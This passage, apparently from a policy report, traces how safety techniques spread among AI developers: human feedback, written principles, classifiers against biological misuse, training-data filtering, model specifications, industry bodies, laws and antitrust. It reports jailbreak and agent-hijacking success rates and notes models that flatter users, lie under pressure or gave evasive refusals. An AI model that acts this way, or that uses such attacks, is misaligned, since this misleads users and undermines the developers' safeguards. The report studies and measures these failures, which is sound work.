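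$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73 percent. When people choose B more often than predicted, training moves the two scores closer together. Because the reward model scores behavior in place of human judges, people had to assess less than 1 percent of what the 2017 systems did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

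| Date | Developer | Use of human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Simulated robots and video games |
| 2019 | OpenAI | First language models |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | Paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Research assistant |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, a research chatbot |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT |
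| March 2023 | Anthropic, Google | Claude and Bard |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2-Chat |
| By August 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 |

By July 2023, feedback training was a key part of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). Bard came out 12 months after the InstructGPT paper, and Llama 2-Chat came out 16 months after it. The lags are shorter when measured from the release of ChatGPT, which showed the public what such a model could do: about 4 months for Claude and Bard, and 8 for Llama 2-Chat. These lags are close to those for reasoning models.

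The much longer gap between 2017 and 2022 is weak evidence about how fast the method spread. Christiano tried it on a language model in mid-2017, but the models of the time weren't good enough for it to look promising.

Researchers carried the method between companies when they changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 paper at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, which published its own version a month after the InstructGPT paper. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and helped lead the InstructGPT team. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first project to use the method on language models, left for DeepMind before it built Sparrow. These moves fit the prediction that methods that depend on tacit knowledge spread with staff. But OpenAI had also published the method, so Google and Meta may have needed only the papers and a good reason to use it.

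Training on human feedback improved the product, which gave developers a reason to adopt it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons. This training used less than 2 percent of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, plus the work of about 40 contractors.

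The training initially made the model worse at some standard language tests, but OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing in some of the original training data. Ouyang and colleagues warned of such losses that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training improved results on almost all their language tests.

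It's unclear whether human feedback made ChatGPT a success. Christiano has since argued that training on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular mainly because anyone could talk to it. A critic replied that feedback training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. This dispute may not matter much for the spread of the technique, because rivals saw a hugely popular product made with human feedback and had little reason to leave the feedback out.

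The safety benefit was also narrower than the commercial one. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when answers had to come from a supplied text, but it usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Anthropic trained its version to be harmless as well as helpful, but Casper and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained this way still flattered users, made things up and could be jailbroken.

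### Training on written principles

Thousands of individual human judgements don't provide a written rule that people can read. DeepMind partly addressed this with Sparrow in September 2022 by breaking good behaviour into written rules for human judges to apply. People who deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

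Three months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model to judge harm. The researchers started with about ten written principles and a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against a principle picked at random, and rewrote them. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons instead of human judgements of harm, but still used human judgements of helpfulness.

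Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles, saves money because human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of labels. A developer can also change a principle without collecting new labels. Anthropic also wanted to fix a fault in its product. Its earlier assistant had learned to dodge awkward questions because human judges had rewarded evasive answers. The new assistant explained its objections instead.

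OpenAI published a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It trains a reasoning model on the text of OpenAI's safety rules so it can work out which rules apply before it answers. The two years between the papers are a poor measure of how long copying takes, because the method needs a model that reasons before answering, and OpenAI had released its first one only three months earlier. Amelia Glaese, first author of the Sparrow paper, also worked on OpenAI's method, so some experience with written rules had moved between the companies.

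A developer that copies a competitor's safety training method may not get the same result. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to their base models, and each developer has its own base models.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) describes a simpler variation, in which the company put its refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Grok 4 reasoned about the policy and refused almost every harmful request in xAI's own tests. The model card came eight months after OpenAI's paper, but xAI may have thought of the method independently, since adding rules to a prompt is an obvious thing to try.

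The prompt was less effective against other problems. Under pressure to lie, Grok 4 still did so on 43 percent of the questions in a test of honesty. Results for AI agents also seem to have become worse in later models:

| Test | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful agent tasks carried out | 14% | 30% |
| Attempts to hijack the agent that succeeded | 2% | 33% |

The later figures are for the single-agent version in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The set-ups may have differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, a developer can keep using a safeguard and no longer get the results it first gave.

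#### Public rules for behaviour

Anthropic published the principles behind Claude in May 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec a year later. Both companies have kept revising these documents. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January, describes the latest version as a crucial part of training. OpenAI calls its own document a formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the November revision similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice.

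Other developers have been slow to follow Anthropic in publishing detailed behavior specifications. By November 2025, 30 months after Anthropic published its principles, only one of the seven others had done so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found none from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain, and Anthropic lets anyone use the text of *Claude's Constitution* for any purpose, so neither cost nor secrecy explains why more developers haven't published similar documents. They may be reluctant because critics could hold them to published rules. They may also have rules they haven't published. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to providing a specification of intended behaviour, according to GovAI's *Requirements for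 Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

Publishing a document also doesn't make a model follow it. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used Anthropic's Petri tool, among other methods, to test models against Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude Sonnet 4 broke Anthropic's constitution in 15.0 percent of tests, and the later Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2.0 percent. The rate at which GPT models broke OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7 to 3.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke Anthropic's constitution in 15.0 percent of tests and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 12.4 percent. Neither company had promised to follow that constitution, so these results aren't failings in themselves, but they suggest that the leading models haven't converged on the same behaviour.

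Outsiders can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from training on the documents. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they get models to follow their specifications and report how well those methods work. A rival could learn more from this information than from the specifications alone.

### Filters for dangerous biology

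A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as allowed and forbidden. It can block a request or an answer even when the main model's training fails. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* described classifiers trained on large numbers of examples that AI models generate from a set of written rules. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

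Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which get round a safeguard on many different questions. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's second version of its classifiers, which uses much less compute.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Resistance to attack | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
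| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a public contest | None |

False refusals fell from 3,800 to about 500 per million harmless requests. The two results for resistance aren't directly comparable, because the first is a success rate in a fixed test and the second comes from more than 1,700 hours of people searching for weaknesses.

Anthropic first replaced its separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased the computing required by 50 percent. Anthropic then added a small probe that sends only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this reduces computing 40-fold compared with running the larger classifier on every conversation. Google DeepMind's best setup for Gemini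 uses much the same idea.

By late August 2025, at most about seven months after Anthropic's first paper, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all reported safeguards against biological misuse. The lag was similar to that for reasoning models. These filters spread quickly for a safety technique, which fits the prediction about self-contained safeguards that need few resources.

Several companies may have built filters at the same time more because their models had reached the same level of ability than because they copied each other. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, all four companies had recently stopped saying that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities and started saying that their best models might have them. Once a company admits that, it needs another argument for releasing the model.

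The essay also found large differences in what the companies disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined their safeguards and gave decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind gave almost no details, and xAI didn't explain what its "filters" were. According to the essay, Grok 4 still answered direct questions about a chemical weapon, though xAI might have deliberately kept its filters narrow.

In November 2025, xAI reported in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that it had trained its filters partly on artificial examples and used Grok to produce attacks on them. This resembles the approach Anthropic took nine months earlier. xAI called the filters input filters, so they seem to check requests but not answers. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had separate sections on model training, safeguards that operate while people use the model, and action against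 abusive accounts.

Meta's safeguards for Muse Spark in 2026 make it the fifth developer with some protection of this kind.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Users can't get a model to reveal a dangerous fact it never learned. Developers can try to keep such facts out of a model by running a classifier over the training data and removing documents on topics such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when researchers removed harmful documents before training in an experiment cited by Ouyang and colleagues. The resulting models wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language.

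In August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* tested data filtering on biological threats. The researchers trained models on filtered and unfiltered data, then asked them about harmless or less sensitive topics that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful.

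Filtering and circuit breaking both had only minor effects on general ability. Circuit breaking was slightly better at suppressing dangerous biology knowledge on multiple-choice questions. Filtering was slightly better when models had to complete a passage without a list of options, a test on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also held up better on average against one kind of automated attack.

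The experiment doesn't show that a developer can remove every danger by filtering. Biological knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a doctor too, so a strict filter could make a large commercial model worse at medicine. A filtered model may also still be able to use dangerous text that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool.

OpenAI seems to have been early among the big developers in filtering hazardous biology out of training data. When it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had reused the filters from GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. xAI reported that same month that it had filtered Grok 4's training data for quality and safety, but it didn't say which topics it removed. The gap between the two is at most 15 months, though xAI's filters may not have covered the same material. Dates for other developers are harder to establish because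 training data is among the things they disclose least. Part of any delay would also come from developers having to wait for their next pre-training run to use a new filter.

### How secret is safety training?

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris tried to estimate how much more AI companies' employees know than well-connected outsiders. He thought private access to one company would help him about as much as seeing all public and semi-public information about AI from two and a half months in the future. The median answer from employees he asked was similar.

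That is one researcher's estimate of how useful secrets would be for making AI go well, not a measurement of how long they last. The 2.5 months of information may include some facts that stay private for years.

Shlegeris thinks insiders' most important advantage is knowing how companies train current models to behave well, what goes wrong and how companies prevent misuse. He ranks knowledge of architecture and algorithms last, because open-weight models already reveal a lot about those and he doubts that companies have many big secrets left. If he is right, secrecy may be holding back safety training more than model design. This counts against the suggestion that developers readily publish their safety work and keep only capability research secret.

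His main example is character training, which gives a model a consistent personality and values. One reader wondered why companies would guard it so closely when it seems less valuable to competitors than methods that raise capability. Another answered that it is already fairly open. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic writes about its models' personas and has worked on an open implementation of the method.

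Outsiders can read what Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models and learn a basic way to train for it, but they can't read exactly how either company combines that training with the reinforcement learning that makes a model better at mathematics or programming. xAI's model card for Grok 4 covers the entire training process in three sentences. Companies may keep some of this secret for commercial reasons, but they may also find it hard to describe the safety training without revealing the capability training.

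Shlegeris also thinks that leading companies share relatively little knowledge that isn't public, so an employee may know more than outsiders only about their own employer. Rivals therefore probably won't learn the missing details through industry gossip. A third reader pointed out that even someone with complete access to a company's information would learn less from it than from running their own experiments. This resembles the argument about absorptive capacity and suggests that publishing a full recipe would most help developers with strong safety teams.

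### What a copy leaves behind

A developer that runs its own model can add safeguards. Ouyang and colleagues list limits on permitted uses, monitoring, removing users who break the rules, and caps on how much anyone can generate. These depend on the company's computers and staff, so if the company publishes the model's weights, someone else can run the model without these safeguards.

A developer that trains its model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, copies only what those answers contain. If the developer asks only about mathematics and programming, its model may learn those skills without being trained on any examples of the original model refusing a dangerous request.

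| Safeguard | If someone downloads the weights | If a rival distils the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback or written principles | Included, but further training can weaken it | Passes on only as far as the copied answers show it |
| Filtered training data | Included, and harder to reverse | The rival's own base model may already know the material |
| System prompt | Left behind unless the new user adds it | Left behind |
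| Classifiers and monitoring | Left behind unless the new user adds them | Left behind |

A company's filters may block attempts to collect dangerous answers directly, but they can't stop a rival from collecting harmless answers that improve its model's general reasoning. The rival's model may then apply that skill to dangerous material it has already learned.

Safeguards can differ widely between developers. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, with a common type of jailbreak. The model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. CAISI was comparing a Chinese company with American ones, and the test doesn't distinguish weak safety training from missing filters. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by small details of the test.

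Better safety training alone wouldn't solve this, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that users can modify DeepSeek's and Meta's published models, whatever behaviour their developers intended. Mistral argues that businesses can add their own safety controls. That works for businesses that want them, but someone planning an attack would leave them out.

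Filtering the training data is more promising for open-weight models because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes more data and expertise than removing a refusal. *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for this reason. But the developer has to decide what to filter before training begins. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them to add a safeguard that a rival invents later.

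## Can shared institutions and laws make safety techniques spread?

Industry bodies mostly make safety techniques easier to learn, while laws mostly make it expensive to go without them. Either may lead a developer to adopt a technique it wouldn't adopt on its own. In the earlier example, adoption costs a developer 2 but saves it only 1.5. Free instructions don't change that choice, but an expected penalty above 0.5 for not adopting does. If a regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 2.

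### The Frontier Model Forum

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that began work in July 2023. Its director lists six members in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into a developer's systems; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use what they receive only for safety and security. A member can use a rival's warning to improve a filter, design a test or create training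 data that fixes a known safety gap.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum seem to use its information-sharing channel. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May the Forum said this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it didn't say which company had changed what. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The contributor thought private channels could still help, because a company's lawyers and press staff may let rivals see research that they wouldn't release to everyone.

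Members have a better record on safety policies than other companies. All six had published one by February 2025. By that December, 6 of the other 14 companies that made the Seoul promise had done so. But the members include some of the richest developers, and companies that already cared about safety were probably more likely to join. Membership also doesn't seem necessary for copying a safeguard, since xAI, which wasn't a member, reported filters against biological misuse at about the same time as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

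The larger problem is that many developers aren't members of the Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI still hasn't joined, and that no start-ups or smaller companies have. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the four developers with no public record of testing for dangerous capabilities, aren't members either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member developers.

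At least one of the outsiders has agreed to government testing. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, a government institution, test their models before release, which brought the number of participating companies to five (AI Law Wiki, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements about 20 months earlier, in August 2024. All five take part voluntarily.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

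In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began talks about creating one, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was involved, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

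Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarised what journalists had learned from people familiar with the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they went ahead without it because a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. They don't appear to have launched the body by early December 2026.

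The companies haven't said how the authority would enforce its standards. FINRA's power comes largely from the law, which requires most American brokers that deal with the public to join, puts FINRA under a government agency's supervision, and lets it expel firms from the business. The AI authority would have no such backing, so it could bind only the companies that chose to join. It might still influence others if large customers or insurers refused to deal with developers it hadn't approved.

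Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless developers had to fix what testers found. Her worry is reasonable because developers rarely document how they respond to outside findings.

The authority would also need standards precise enough for an auditor to check. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison of companies' safety policies with formal international standards, found that the standards are often abstract and don't keep pace with AI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes another project, Appia, meant to turn such standards into practical criteria for assessors. If it works, a small developer could adopt a tested procedure instead of interpreting a general principle.

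### What the laws require

Governments have mostly required developers to write down how they manage risks and to report on what they do.

| Rule | Takes effect | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Companies that sign; the safety chapter covers the most capable models | Write a safety framework, assess each model, send reports to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents |
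| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Similar duties, but incident reports within 72 hours |

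The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance in some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The EU AI Act's duties and SB 53 can't explain most of the safety policies that companies have published, because twelve companies had published theirs by March 2025, before either took effect. The Seoul promise, which carried no penalty, fits the timing much better, although some companies may also have been preparing for the AI Act, which became law in 2024.

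xAI may have responded to the law when it began publishing test results. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August, the month the EU's duties began. However, the Act gave models already on the market until August 2027 to comply, and researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised xAI for the missing report. The timing fits either explanation.

Mistral signed the EU code in 2025 but still had no public safety policy in June 2026. It may not have broken the code, which requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish a summary only if needed to deal with a risk. A regulator could therefore know about safety practices that never appear in a public count, but rivals can't learn from the details of unpublished frameworks.

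SB 53 makes more information public and discourages developers from quietly ignoring their own policies, but it lets them decide how strict those policies are. A developer can weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally hold back models.

The penalties also differ greatly. A violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.001 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could matter even to the largest developers, but the EU has had this power only since August 2026, too recently to show much effect.

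A federal law could make American requirements more uniform. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June proposal from OpenAI to copy SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law and stop states from setting their own rules. In July, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced a bill that would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An earlier draft would have licensed the auditors through CAISI and set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Audits could show whether developers actually use the safeguards they describe, which a published policy alone can't do.

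### Rules and promises in China

China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register before launch. A 2024 technical standard describes a test in which the company prepares questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

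Chinese developers therefore have a strong reason to adopt filters and refusal training, at least for material the government forbids, which includes political content as well as fraud and violence. These methods don't automatically protect against other dangers. DeepSeek offers a public service under these rules, yet its model did very badly in CAISI's jailbreak test. A model can refuse direct questions in a test and still fail when somebody disguises the request or runs the model without the company's filters.

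Voluntary promises seem to have changed less. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments included testing their models for safety before release. Eighteen months later, none of these three had publicly reported any tests for dangerous capabilities, though they may run such tests privately.

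### Does antitrust law stop rivals from sharing?

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from cooperating in ways that harm their customers. American courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge many others by whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. If two developers agree to delay their models for safety testing, a court might treat the agreement as a safety measure or as an illegal limit on what customers can buy.

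An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its motive is good. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence.

Sharing a jailbreak carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a delay, but Just Security argues that company lawyers can hold up even simple exchanges. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask the authorities for an opinion, but getting one often takes months. Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation by outsiders, and hadn't discussed how to counter it at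 all.

Others think antitrust law is a smaller obstacle. Claims Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company didn't need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate. A developer also doesn't need an agreement to read a rival's paper, so antitrust law can't explain why it ignores a safeguard published there. Antitrust fears are most likely to slow the exchange of unpublished know-how and attempts to adopt a costly safeguard together.

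#### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so one company could send engineers to help a rival install a safeguard.
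- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

The listed risks include theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that dangerously improves itself. The list omits many everyday harms, such as flattery or bad medical advice.

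A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. A company that received help would need internal controls to limit other uses of that help. These conditions make it harder to share commercial secrets under cover of the exemption, but they also make the exemption a poor fit for methods that improve both safety and the product. A rival that learned a training recipe this way might struggle to show that it used the recipe only for security.

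The Justice Department could still ask a court to block an agreement that seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall. The public might never hear of an agreement, because the bill would keep companies' notices of planned delays secret. Outsiders measuring how safety practices spread could then miss some of the most important examples.

Google supported the bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption apparently hadn't become law by mid-November, when the Chamber of Commerce published its experts' answers on whether the industry needed one. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help.

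An article in Just Security argues that guidance wouldn't be enough, because it can't protect a company from private lawsuits or state law. The article comes from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, so it isn't neutral, but its argument has a precedent. In 2014 the authorities issued a reassuring statement about sharing information on cyberattacks, and Congress still passed a law to protect such sharing the next year.

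### Do such rules protect the largest companies?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration was blunter, calling the leading AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", or seeking protection from competition, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

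Fixed costs partly support this criticism. If audits and reports cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 5 percent of revenue for a company that earns $100 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns $10 billion. SB 53 addresses this by applying its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same cost would be less than 1 percent. A standards body has a similar threshold only if its founders write one into its rules.

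The content of a standard can also favour whoever writes it. If the planned authority required developers to monitor every use of a model, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply with their closed models, but no company could comply for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Such a rule might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but for a less capable model it would mostly remove a competitor. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition.

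An agreement to slow down might not protect the leaders, though. If they delayed their models by three months while outsiders kept working, they could lose most of a four-month lead. They would be more likely to keep their lead if they agreed to give only trusted customers access to new models, which Just Security discusses as a way to hinder distillation. Just Security also argues that the exemption would help smaller developers, which have fewer lawyers and aren't in the Forum.

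The other common complaint is that rules spread paperwork instead of safer practices. Most companies' safety policies received low grades, which supports this complaint. The best reply is that a written commitment gives employees, auditors and courts something to hold a company to. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes a framework and then doesn't follow it breaks the law, whereas before 2026 it would mainly have risked embarrassment. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

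## Do safety techniques spread more slowly when like is compared with like?

Safety techniques with little commercial benefit have mostly spread more slowly than capability techniques of similar cost and openness. Safety techniques that improve the product, or help a developer justify releasing a model, have spread about as fast. Few cases have known dates, so one company's decision can change the numbers a lot.

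The table covers seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. For each technique, one developer was first and the other six are potential followers, so the median lag is the average of the third and fourth shortest lags. The last column gives the depth of adoption that the dates refer to.

| Technique | First user | Median lag | Adopted within 24 months | Depth |
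|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | |
| Training models to reason | OpenAI, September 2024 | About 6 months | At least 5 of 6 | Tried |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic, November 2024 | Unknown | At least 2 of 6 | Announced |
| **Both** | | | | |
| Human feedback in a chatbot | OpenAI, November 2022 | Unknown | At least 3 of 6 | Tried |
| **Safety** | | | | |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, February 2025 | At most 12 months | At least 4 of 6 (after 22 months) | Routine |
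| Frontier safety policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | 17 months | 4 of 6 | Announced |
| Reported tests for cyberattacks | OpenAI, March 2023 | 20.5 months | 3 of 6 | Tried |
| Reported tests for deception | Google DeepMind, March 2024 | At most 22 months | At least 3 of 6 | Tried |
| Sparse autoencoders | Anthropic, October 2023 | Unknown | At least 2 of 6 | Tried |
| Interpretability in a release assessment or product | Anthropic, September 2025 | Too early | At least 1 of 6 (after 15 months) | Tried |
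| Public rules for model behaviour | Anthropic, May 2023 | More than 30 months | 1 or 2 of 6 | Announced |

"Unknown" means that too few followers have a date. The clock for human feedback starts with ChatGPT, not with the 2017 paper.

The starting date also matters for cyberattack tests. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek were new or didn't yet exist in March 2023. Counting xAI's lag from its first model lowers the median to 16.5 months and raises the share to 4 of 6. That median is still nearly three times the median for reasoning.

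### Pairs of similar techniques

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a safety policy and public rules for model behaviour, all of which take little effort to adopt. OpenAI adopted the protocol after 4 months, a safety policy after 3 and public rules after 12. Google DeepMind adopted the protocol after 5 months and a safety policy after 8, but had published no detailed rules after 30. Neither effort nor secrecy can explain why public rules spread so slowly. But these two companies adopted safety policies almost as fast as the protocol, so safety techniques don't always spread slowly.

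Public safety and capability benchmarks are an even closer match, because any developer can run either kind. Even with xAI's missing results added, the seven developers in Stanford HAI's count reported about five times as many capability results as safety results. All of them except xAI reported more capability results. Stanford HAI had already pointed out this gap in 2024 and 2025.

Almost all the developers report scores on AIME, a mathematics contest whose 2025 questions were less than a year old when these models came out, but few report scores on BBQ, a test of social bias from 2021. The newness of safety tests therefore doesn't explain why fewer developers report them.

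Developers have even copied a test without copying its use for safety. Z.ai presented its score on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds software flaws, as a measure of skill. In September 2026, Google's chief executive likewise advertised a CyberGym score of 86.2 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, according to *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026). Google does assess danger separately. Its October safety report for Gemini 4 Argon covers biological and cyber risks and includes outside testing.

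Among expensive methods, human feedback is the closest match for reasoning, because both change the whole model and rivals had a popular OpenAI product to react to each time. Anthropic released a model trained with human feedback about 4 months after ChatGPT, and its first reasoning model 5.4 months after OpenAI's. Google took about 4 months for human feedback and 6.4 months for reasoning. Meta took 8 months for human feedback, and still had no reasoning model about 7 months after OpenAI's.

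The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had published its human feedback method but kept its reasoning method secret. None of the techniques dated here is at once expensive, secret and useful only for safety, so these cases can't show how slowly such a technique would spread.

### Grades for nine companies

Adoption dates don't show whether a technique worked. Researchers can also compare developers' results, but two companies can get similar results by different methods.

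In the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades, which the institute converted to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
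| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
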